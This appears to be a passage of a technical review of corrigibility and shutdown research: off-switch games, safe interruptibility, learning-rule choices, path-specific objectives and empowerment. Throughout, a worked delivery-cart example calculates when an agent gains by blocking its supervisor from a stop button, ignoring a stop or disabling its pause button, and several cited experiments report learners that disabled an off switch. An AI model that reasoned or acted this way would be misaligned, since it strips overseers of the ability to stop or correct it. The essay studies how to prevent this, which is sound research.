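The differences are large for such a small study, but the conditions made learning easier because the researchers had decided what every participant should want and had told the robot which feature of the task might need changing. The lack of improvement in predictability also matters more for a supervisor than for someone having a cup fetched, because a supervisor has to know what a push will do before she relies on it.

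Real pushes are also imprecise. Someone who pulls the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and the robot then learns that she likes tilted cups. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) changed the rule so that each push adjusts only the feature it affects most. In simulation, a clumsy user had to correct this robot during an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for a robot that adjusted every feature. With real people, the restricted rule did better when two features needed correcting, but when only the height was wrong, the robot that adjusted every feature learned the right height more accurately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together, because one push may make sense only in light of another.

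All these methods assume that a person who pushes the robot is expressing a view about the task. A handler who pulls on the tether to catch a stumbling robot isn't doing that, and neither is a visitor who bumps into the cart. A supervisor who shoves the cart away from a child wants it to move now, but may not mind if it uses that aisle tomorrow.

The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues kept only a single best estimate of the weights. This lets the robot respond to a push in real time, but it discards the uncertainty that gives a robot a reason to wait in the off-switch game. Larger assistance problems have since become manageable in software. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a system called AssistanceZero worked as a helper in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

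### A supervisor who makes mistakes

The guarantee in the off-switch game depends on a supervisor who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always assume its supervisor is infallible. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

Suppose the delivery cart now puts the probability of harm at only 0.05. The supervisor stops a good delivery with probability *e* and lets a harmful one through with the same probability.

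- Leaving her way free is worth 0.95 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.05 × *e* × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5*e*.
- Blocking her is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) − 1 = 7.5.

Blocking becomes the better option once *e* exceeds 2 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.19. Nearly all the loss comes from good deliveries that she stops needlessly, because good deliveries far outnumber harmful ones. If a supervisor catches every harmful delivery but also stops a quarter of the good ones to be safe, the free route is worth only 7.1. The cart would then block her, even though most safety officers would advise her to be this cautious.

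The more confident the cart is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

| Probability of harm, as the cart estimates it | Free route, no errors | Blocking | Error rate above which blocking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the cart is certain that the delivery is good, so it counts every stop as an error. This is the original example, with its threshold of 0.1. The cart tolerates any errors at all only because blocking has a downside.

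Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

*advantage of waiting = σ² × (her responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)*

Her responsiveness is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if something random, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and the first term shrinks with it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions about the shape of beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. It solves the problem for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

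So the incentive is strongest in a new robot and fades over months of uneventful work. A robot that has good grounds for its confidence loses little by trusting itself, but a robot can also be confident without good grounds. Suppose the cart puts the probability of harm at 0.05 when it is really 0.4, and its supervisor errs a quarter of the time. The cart calculates that blocking is worth 7.5 and the free route 6.9, when they are really worth −3 and 2.5.

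Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend giving the robot as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants.

Many learning systems don't do even that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the game around a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices between pairs of options. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy choices and then had to act, do nothing or ask. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Among the methods that tracked uncertainty, approximations that took less computation led to much the same decisions as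 the most exact method. Encouragingly, this suggests that a robot needs only a rough idea of its own uncertainty. The paper also shows that if asking has any drawback, a robot with no uncertainty bypasses even a perfectly rational human. Asking always has a drawback in a warehouse, where someone may have to walk over and look.

### Hearing a stop and obeying it

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which even rare mistakes by the user make asking worse than acting alone. An AI assistant is 90 per cent sure that its user wants an expensive hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better not to ask. This threshold is much lower than the cart's 0.19 because bypassing the user carries no penalty here and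 an unwanted booking does little damage.

Neth also distinguishes learning the user's answer from deferring to it, which the original argument treated as the same thing. Learning the answer can't hurt an assistant of this kind, but deferring means the assistant has to act on it. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the assistant may as well listen to her reply and then book the hotel whatever she says.

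The delivery cart has the same gap. If the probability of harm is 5 per cent and the supervisor errs 15 per cent of the time, the cart leaves her way free, because blocking her would lose more than it gains. If she then presses the button, the probability of harm rises to 23 per cent. Carrying on is still worth about 3.1, while stopping is worth 0, so a cart that could ignore the button would do so. The cart's uncertainty is not enough to make it stop for this supervisor, so stopping depends on the wiring that cuts the motors.

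Neth argues against building a robot to assume that its supervisors never err, because many of the jobs people want it to do require an accurate picture of human psychology. He also questions whether real agents would always value information, since some reasonable ways of weighing risk lead an agent to avoid evidence that might mislead it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic, at least about catastrophes. He argues that a human request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may follow, especially if people can express how worried they are. An agent that cares about human preferences should take the warning seriously, and may then prefer to be shut down. The cart example supports this if the signal is reliable enough. Suppose the supervisor has a separate emergency signal that she gives in 95 per cent of harmful cases and in one harmless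 case in a thousand. Hearing it raises the cart's estimate of the probability of harm from 5 to 98 per cent.

But a cart that began with a probability of one in a million would reach only about 0.1 per cent after the same signal, and would carry on. This part of Neth's objection seems the hardest to answer. Goal uncertainty was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward. If supervisors can err, designers have to write down the right starting probabilities instead, which is presumably just as difficult.

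The calculation also leaves out the supervisor's authority. The cart gives way to her only to the extent that she is a reliable source, so it would defer more to a visitor who errs 2 per cent of the time than to a supervisor who errs 20 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Milli and colleagues found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. That may well be true, but someone who presses a stop button generally wants the machine to stop without first assessing her judgement.

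### What each side cannot see

In the original game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a limitation, because a robot with another source of information about *U* might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Suppose the first set of figures applies, with a 0.4 probability of harm, but the delivery cart can now check a stock database to find out whether a delivery is harmful. The supervisor's stops can then add only mistakes. If the cart checks the database and doesn't block her, it earns 6 − 6*e*. If it checks and blocks her, it earns 5, so it blocks her once she errs more than about 17 per cent of the time. Without the database, blocking her was worth −3, so the cart would never have gained by it. An engineer who connected the cart to better data would therefore have accidentally given it an incentive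 to block her.

The supervisor may also lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant with a program for deleting a user's files. The program is either legacy or modern code, and only the assistant can tell which. The user's operating system is either version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the program:

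| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, since running the program would lose her 1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. That policy is worth 1. With legacy code, though, she refuses when she would have gained 3 and agrees when she will lose 1. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. This policy is worth 7/4, and it is best even though the user is perfectly rational and she and the assistant want the same thing.

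Two obvious remedies, giving the user more information and letting the assistant communicate more, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she knows the whole number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which letting the assistant send one extra message turns an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often this would happen.

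In this game, the assistant doesn't need to bypass the user if it can tell her everything it has observed, because always deferring to her is then among the best policies. This is practical when the observation is a fact about a file, but a cart with several cameras observes far more than anyone could take in while walking to a button. And although bypassing the user serves her interests in the game, she can't confirm that, since a cart that bypasses its supervisor because it knows better looks to her just like one that is mistaken.

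*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the same game but makes the agent accept correction through a small set of utilities rather than through uncertainty about the goal. *The Oversight Game* describes the scheme as lexicographic, meaning a lower-ranked utility counts only when the higher-ranked ones are tied, so no delivery could outweigh a working off switch. The switch counts as working if an "off" reply from the human would turn the agent off, so a cart could pass that test while parked in front of the wall button.

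## Keeping the supervisor's interventions out of what the agent optimises

An agent that treats being stopped as evidence has to judge how reliable that evidence is, and it may overrule a supervisor who errs too often. Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016 that an agent should instead draw no conclusions from being stopped and learn its task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to keep anyone away from a stop button, because it doesn't consider the button when deciding what to do.

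### The robot in the rain

Their example is a warehouse robot that learns by *reinforcement*, trying out actions and gradually coming to prefer those that lead to more reward. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching to about 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers still want the boxes fetched.

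Deleting interrupted trips from the robot's experience is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If a supervisor stops a cart only when its load shifts, for example, the remaining trips contain no shifting loads. Switching off learning whenever someone presses the button may not keep the robot from learning to prevent interruptions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learner might happen to lock a door, find that its trials then last longer and collect more reward, and learn to lock the door without any knowledge of the button. The paper proposes continuing the interrupted task in a simulation, so that a stop no longer cuts off the reward.

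Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. While the interruption lasts, an *interruption policy* picks the actions, for instance by standing still or backing away from an edge. The probability that the robot takes a given action is then

*θ × I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the robot's own policy)*

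Here *I* is a number from 0 to 1 indicating whether the situation calls for an interruption, perhaps because the operator has sent a signal, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

Any policy can have interruptions added to it in this way, but what matters is the policy the robot learns underneath. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent as safely interruptible if it still learns a policy that would collect the most reward if no interruption ever occurred again. The paper extends this idea to several agents learning at once, which is harder because stopping one cart also changes what the cart behind it experiences.

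The proof that the cart will find the best policy requires it to keep trying everything, so θ cannot simply be 1. If the supervisor always stopped the cart at the top of a ramp, it would never learn what lies beyond. The proof therefore lets some interruptions fail, with θ rising towards 1 over time. For example, Orseau and Armstrong allow θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, the cart would still ignore about one press in fourteen. A smaller constant in the formula makes failures rarer but also slows exploration. No safety engineer would accept such a stop button near people, so a real cart would have to do this part of its learning in a simulator, or do without the guarantee wherever the supervisor always stops it.

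Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down. The proof does show that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance, but nobody could build this agent because no computer can carry out its calculations.

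*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly, as people being able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, with mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to put those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. This is a requirement on the equipment, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's definition deals with what the cart learns. A cart could therefore meet the Consensus's requirement and still learn to choose routes that make presses less likely.

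### What the learning rule records

Langlois and Everitt give a simpler and more general account. The usual mathematical description of a task, a *Markov decision process*, lists the possible states and actions, the reward for each action, and the probability of each next state. They add a rule that gives, for any action the policy selects, the probability of each action the machine might actually execute. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The modification could come from a supervisor taking over, a safety filter, a damaged motor or random noise.

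Whether the agent learns to avoid modifications depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Many learners keep a table of estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward they expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward *r* it has just received plus an estimate for the next state, *s′*. *Q-learning* uses the best action available there:

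*new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, any action) − Q(s, a)]*

The number α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. *Sarsa* uses one particular next action, *a′*:

*new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

In *empirical Sarsa*, *a′* is the action the agent actually took, including any action the supervisor substituted. In *virtual Sarsa*, the agent draws *a′* from its own policy, so it uses the action it would have taken without intervention. Orseau and Armstrong had already suggested this change under the name Safe Sarsa.

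Suppose the delivery cart has taken the free route and reached the point where its supervisor can stop it. Driving on from there is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. The cart's current estimate for the free route is 8, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. On this trip, the supervisor stops the cart.

- With Q-learning, the new estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 9.
- With empirical Sarsa, it is 8 + 0.5 × (0 − 8) = 4.

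The same stop raises the Q-learning estimate for the free route and lowers the empirical Sarsa estimate. Over many trips, with the supervisor stopping the cart 40 per cent of the time, the estimates settle at 10 for Q-learning and 6 for empirical Sarsa. Blocking her is worth 9 under both rules, because nobody replaces the cart's actions after that. A cart using empirical Sarsa therefore blocks her, while one using Q-learning does not.

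This works only if the cart records the action it actually took. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, in their simulated warehouse with an off switch. The interruptions did not affect what Rainbow learned to do, as the theory predicts, but only after a small code change made it learn from the action executed rather than the action proposed. Without that change, a cart that was stopped would record "drive on" even though it stood still. Driving on would then appear to be worth 6 on average, and blocking would look better again.

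A hard-wired stop button makes this mistake easy, because the software's log may still show "drive on" after the button has cut the power. The button should therefore also send a signal to the learning program.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods on two small grids adapted from Leike and colleagues. The off-switch grid is the simulated warehouse described earlier. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, including steps it spends stuck while interrupted.

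In the other grid, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50. The whisky earns 5 immediately, but afterwards 90 per cent of the agent's moves are random. It may then take a long time to reach the coin, so a sensible agent walks round the flask.

The fourth method, an *evolution strategy*, tries many variations of a whole policy and keeps the ones with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual steps.

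| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. In this model, a supervisor's stop and the whisky have the same form of effect, since both make the machine execute something other than what its policy chose. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value each state as if the agent will be able to carry out its choices from there. They therefore assign no benefit to disabling the switch and no harm to drinking the whisky, which adds 5 points on the way to the coin. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for what the machine will actually do, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the switch.

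The grids were tiny, and Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid further to speed up learning. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa also alternated between strategies in the off-switch grid, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate. But the results agree with their proofs, and the pattern would be hard to explain otherwise. Langlois and Everitt also correct Leike and colleagues, who had attributed the difference to whether a method learns about the policy it is currently following (*on-policy*) or about the best possible one (*off-policy*). That explanation doesn't fit virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but leaves the switch alone.

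The whisky problem matters for physical robots too. Suppose the cart's shortest route crosses a patch of oil that makes its wheels slip. If the cart records each slip as a replaced action and ignores replaced actions, it will keep driving through the oil. Langlois and Everitt's solution lets the designer decide, case by case, what counts as a modification. The cart would record the action it executed when the supervisor stops it, but the action it chose when it slips, so that slipping counts as an ordinary consequence of taking that route. This requires the cart to tell a stop from a slip. It also fails if the modification depends on the policy as a whole, as when a supervisor inspects the cart's program before deciding whether to let it run.

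The guarantees don't extend to every popular method either. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a policy to raise its reward, and engineers often use them to train walking robots. In tests by Leike and colleagues, one of these methods, A2C, learned to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt found that another, REINFORCE, behaved differently from all four methods in the table, and left a precise description of its behaviour to future work.

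### Interventions that do not replace an action

A supervisor in the same room can intervene in ways that no designer has connected to the learning rule. She may stand in front of the cart, pull on its tether or push it aside. The cart's policy still selects "drive on", but driving on no longer moves the cart forward. Even Q-learning will then assign a lower value to places within her reach, and the cart will steer away from them. Orseau and Armstrong intended their method to cover only the kinds of interruption that the designers specify. For it to cover a pull on the tether, the cart would need a sensor that recognises the pull and records it as a replaced action.

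Q-learning does not protect against interventions that arrive as rewards. Leike and colleagues built another grid in which stepping on a certain square costs 30 points, but only if the supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut over the square when she was away, so Rainbow responded to punishment even though it was indifferent to the off switch. The drone in Hamilton's story lost points whenever its operator said "no", so Q-learning would not have protected the operator.

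The method also has a drawback when it works as intended. Suppose the supervisor stops the cart 40 per cent of the time when it uses the main aisle, because people are packing there. Another aisle is slower, so a delivery through it is worth only 8, but she never stops the cart in that aisle.

| Policy | Q-learning | Empirical Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle, leaving her way free | 10 | 6 |
| Slower aisle | 8 | 8 |
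| Main aisle, blocking her | 9 | 9 |

The cart whose objective ignores interruptions keeps returning to the packers, so the supervisor has to keep stopping it. The cart whose objective counts interruptions would switch to the slower aisle, except that blocking the supervisor scores even higher. People usually want a machine to avoid being stopped by behaving better, not by getting in the way, and neither objective distinguishes between the two.

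Orseau and Armstrong could reply that they assume a correct reward function, so if disturbing the packers matters, the designers should have included it. That is a fair answer for their robot in the rain, because its designers do want it to keep going outside. But a supervisor on a warehouse floor often intervenes because of something the designers forgot, and on this view the cart learns nothing about it from her.

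### Causal influence diagrams

Q-learning ignores the supervisor as a by-product of how it updates its table. A more deliberate approach is to draw what the agent can affect and then remove the parts it should not use. This can be done with a *causal influence diagram*, the cause-and-effect diagram used to define an instrumental incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes three kinds of node in the diagram: the agent's decisions, the utilities it tries to maximise, and everything else. Dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

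One of their examples is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Her fitness is the utility, and it depends on her diet and her physical activity. The program can't measure activity, so a dotted arrow runs to its decision from her step count instead. For the delivery cart, two chains matter:

- *route → her access to the button → stop → delivery*
- *route → travel time → delivery*

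The first chain gives the cart an incentive to control her access to the button and her decision to press it. *The Veto Variable* likewise describes a human override as a decision node that the agent may have an incentive to control. If the designers could remove the first chain and keep the second, the cart would still try to be quick but would have no incentive to influence her.

Everitt and colleagues showed how to do something similar in *Agent Incentives*. A program that earns reward for clicks may try to change its users' opinions so that they click more predictably. The paper suggests rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original preferences, so that it earns nothing by changing the real user's mind.

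*MONA* (2025) applies the same analysis to a training method in which the agent looks only one step ahead and gets an additional reward if an overseer approves of that step. It proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the approval, whereas an ordinary learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A cart trained this way would have no incentive to block someone for the sake of a later delivery, but it would still have an incentive to make the blocking look acceptable to the overseer.

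### Holding her decision fixed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for removing unwanted chains. It divides the state of the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, for which a suitable reward is hard to specify and through which an agent could easily do harm if it acted on it deliberately. The supervisor's decision to stop the cart fits both conditions well. Rewarding the cart when she presses the button would encourage it to provoke her, and rewarding it when she doesn't would encourage it to obstruct her. She is also easy to obstruct or mislead.

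The agent then scores each action by a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as staying parked.
2. The agent predicts what the delicate part would do if it took the default action.
3. For each action it is considering, it predicts the ordinary part of the world as usual but keeps the delicate part as predicted in step 2.
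4. It adds up the reward in that imagined world and picks the action with the highest total.

The score of action *a* is *U(a, Z(ā))*, where *ā* is the default action and *Z(ā)* is the delicate part as it would be if the agent took the default action.

If the delivery cart took its supervisor's button presses into account when scoring routes, it could favour staying parked, because she would then have no reason to press the button. The cart therefore scores every route as though she won't press it.

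| Policy | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her way to the button free | 6 | 10 |
| Stand between her and the button | 9 | 9 |
| Drive slowly only where she can see it | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The free route now has the highest score, so the cart leaves her alone. Driving slowly to mislead her would still lower the score by 0.5, and the cart gets no credit for the stops it avoids. Better prediction doesn't make blocking worthwhile either. A cart that blocked her only on the 40 per cent of trips when she was about to press would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, compared with 10 if it never blocked her. This also avoids the weakness of the earlier fixes, which required a designer to decide how large the penalty for blocking should be.

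Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent barges her into the river. The method treats her position as the delicate part and holds it at "on the path", so the agent plans as if the short path were blocked whatever it does, and it takes the long one.

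The agent still responds to whether she is there. In a version where it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes knocks her into the river by accident, then takes the short path because the way is clear. The same rule would let a cart take advantage of a supervisor's absence if she had walked to the far end of the hall for her own reasons.

The choice of default action matters because a cart that plans as though it will never be stopped makes no preparations for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong noticed this problem with scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night, before which the agent should leave its work in good order. *Human Control* (2023) describes a remedy called *causal indifference*. The agent plans for both possibilities, a shutdown instruction and none, with fixed weights, and disregards any influence it has over which one occurs. The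 paper shows that this is a special case of a path-specific objective.

Suppose the delivery cart receives a penalty of 0.5 for strapping down the box and a penalty of 3 if an unstrapped box falls off in a sudden stop. A cart that assumes no stops won't use straps. If it assumes a 40 per cent chance of a stop on every route, straps avoid an expected penalty of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so they are worth using. Blocking the supervisor still only adds a penalty of 1, because the cart's calculation uses the same 40 per cent whether it blocks her or not. Assuming a fixed chance of a stop therefore seems better for a machine that shares a floor with people.

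Obtaining the numbers is harder than using them, because the cart has to estimate what would happen if it blocked the supervisor and she acted as though it had not. Nobody can stage that as an experiment, and Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the answer. Designers can instead run a simulator with a policy they trust, write a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. All three remove the incentive, even when the estimate is inaccurate. The method also assumes that designers can separate the delicate part from the rest of the world, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is difficult outside simple models.

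### A shortcut past the button

A path-specific objective removes an incentive, but it does not prevent side effects, such as the cart parking in front of the conveyor's stop button. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it through side effects. They compare a stable but delicate part to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right way but survives being used as a mallet.

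Whether the cart gains by blocking the supervisor's access to a wall button depends on the layout of the shelves. Suppose the route that blocks her delays the cart, so the cart loses 1 by taking it. If someone rearranges the shelves and that route becomes a shortcut, the cart instead gains 1 by arriving early.

| Policy | Path-specific objective, original floor | Path-specific objective, with the shortcut |
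|---|---|---|
| Leave her way to the button free | 10 | 10 |
| Stand between her and the button | 9 | 11 |

The cart blocks her. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it obtain utility. The cart's objective gives it no credit for preventing a stop, so by that definition it does not block her intentionally.

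On the earlier figures, the shortcut leaves her seven points worse off. Forty per cent of deliveries would do her 20 points of harm, and she stops exactly those if the cart leaves her way to the button free, which is worth 6 points to her. With the shortcut, all the harmful deliveries go through, and the total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) + 1 = −1. The cart would have taken the shortcut for far less than the one point it gains, because its comparison gives no weight to her access to the button.

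Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiment. They simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. When they treated the users' preferences as the delicate part, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in those preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But the preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people what they already liked.

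How often a cart would accidentally block someone from reaching a stop button depends on the building. Stop buttons tend to be near the places where machines work, and the carts have to go there too, so such accidents may not be rare. Moving the button away from every short route would help without any change to the cart. Where the shelves move every week, no position is likely to stay clear for long, and the cart would need its own reason to take a longer route, such as a value placed on the supervisor's control.

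## The supervisor's control as something the agent must preserve

A cart that leaves button presses out of its calculations will still park in front of the button if that is the quickest way to its destination. Some researchers conclude that indifference is not enough, and that the agent should also keep the supervisor able to act. *Human Control* points out that the earliest indifference methods give an agent no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down. Causal indifference corrects this, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep its supervisor informed. Soares and colleagues had required more in their 2015 definition of a *corrigible* agent, meaning one that accepts correction. Such an agent should tend to repair its shutdown button if it breaks, or at least tell someone.

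### Control measured in bits

To preserve her control, an agent needs some measure of it. Let *A* be what a person does and *S′* the state of the world some time later. The *mutual information* between them is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S′*:

*I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)*

*H(S′)* is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and *H(S′ | A)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the supervisor did. Empowerment is the largest value of *I(A; S′)* over all the ways she might choose her actions.

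Suppose the supervisor can press a button to stop the delivery cart or leave it moving. If she presses half the time, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, and knowing her action removes all of it. No other way of choosing gives more, so a reachable button gives her 1 bit of control. If the cart blocks her way to the button, it keeps moving whatever she does, and she has 0 bits. If her press gets through only half the time, she has about 0.32 bits.

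Empowerment depends on what the supervisor could do, not what she usually does. If she presses once in a hundred trips, her actual behaviour conveys only 0.08 bits, but she still has 1 bit of empowerment. A cart that protected empowerment would therefore treat her the same as a supervisor who intervenes often, unlike the original cart.

### Robots that protect a person's options

Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a substitute for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must preserve themselves. They argued that nobody has found a way to define "harm" for a machine, but that a robot can calculate empowerment if it can predict the results of actions. The robot also needs to pick out the person and know what she can do and perceive.

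In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past, and low when the robot stands right beside her. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore clear her path and keep out of her way, even without a rule for either.

Salge and Polani also measured *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, the person's influence over the robot through the channel from her actions to its sensors. They simulated a robot that shuts down whenever someone comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher when the robot is at that distance from her, because she can decide whether it moves by stepping forwards or back. A robot that maximised transfer empowerment would therefore stay where she could stop it. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall at the same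 distance, because her control over its position reduces its own.

The supervisor's influence over the robot needs its own measure because general empowerment counts every bit equally. If she can walk to 1,024 distinguishable places and can also choose whether to stop the cart, she has 2,048 possible outcomes, or 11 bits. If the cart blocks the stop button but moves some boxes so that she can walk to 2,048 places, she still has 11 bits. Salge and Polani expect a bit of general empowerment to be worth more than a bit of influence over the robot. That may be right for a household companion, but a supervisor would surely prefer the stop button to access to 1,024 more places.

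### Human power as the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that empowerment ignores people's goals and mistakes. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates the probability *p* that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power is then

*W = log₂ (sum of p² over all her possible goals)*

Squaring *p* favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in total, is worth 0 bits. The robot doesn't try to guess which goal the supervisor has.

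One test of the idea used a small simulated grid in which a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot was rewarded only for the person's power, and in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a good demonstration that a robot can help a person without knowing her goal, though the test had only one person and one obvious obstacle.

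Allowing for human mistakes also gives the robot a reason to check its orders, which pure empowerment does not provide. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate that if a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the robot should ask her to confirm once before obeying.

The 2025 paper combines the power of several people by assigning each person a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is 2 to the power −*W*, or one divided by the person's effective number of goals. Losing one's last binary choice raises the penalty from 0.5 to 1, and no gain to one other person who already has a choice can offset that increase. Heitzig and Potham compare this to a minimal individual right. But the penalty does little to protect a supervisor who has many other choices. If losing the stop button reduces her power from 11 bits to 10, her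 penalty rises by only about 0.0005.

The robot may disable its own pause button. Suppose a person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help and 9 while it is paused, and a working pause button adds one more in either case. Suppose also that the robot expects her to keep it paused 1 per cent of the time.

- With the button disabled, the average penalty is 1/100 = 0.0100.
- With the button enabled, it is 0.99 × 1/101 + 0.01 × 1/10 = 0.0108.

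The robot therefore disables the button to preserve the supervisor's power. The 2025 paper reports that such a robot disables its buttons only if the supervisor could achieve about one goal without its help. The comparison above puts the threshold at about 49 goals, so the published figure looks like an algebra error. The 2026 paper concludes, with more qualifications, that the robot will usually allow a pause unless the person is too likely to use the button or loses too much while the robot is paused. It also concludes that the robot will usually disable a button that destroys it.

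The more useful the robot believes it is, the more reason it sees to stay on. Like the original cart, it treats her press as a chance event, so it counts the help she loses during a pause but not the mistake she may have been trying to stop.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* defines control by how the agent and supervisor interact. The agent acts, the supervisor either requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent responds. It calls an agent *shutdown instructable* if the agent has three properties.

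| Property | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | A request to shut down would always shut down the agent and any other agents it has created | Ignoring the request, or leaving another machine to carry on |
| Vigilance | The supervisor requests a shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, given the information she has | Threatening, deceiving or obstructing her so that she fails to make the request |
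| Caution | If the agent were always shut down, the average result would be no worse than neutral | Making itself too costly to switch off |

A cart parked in front of the stop button on the wall may still be obedient, because it would stop if the supervisor pressed the button. But it does not meet the vigilance requirement, because she cannot reach the button to request a stop when she needs to.

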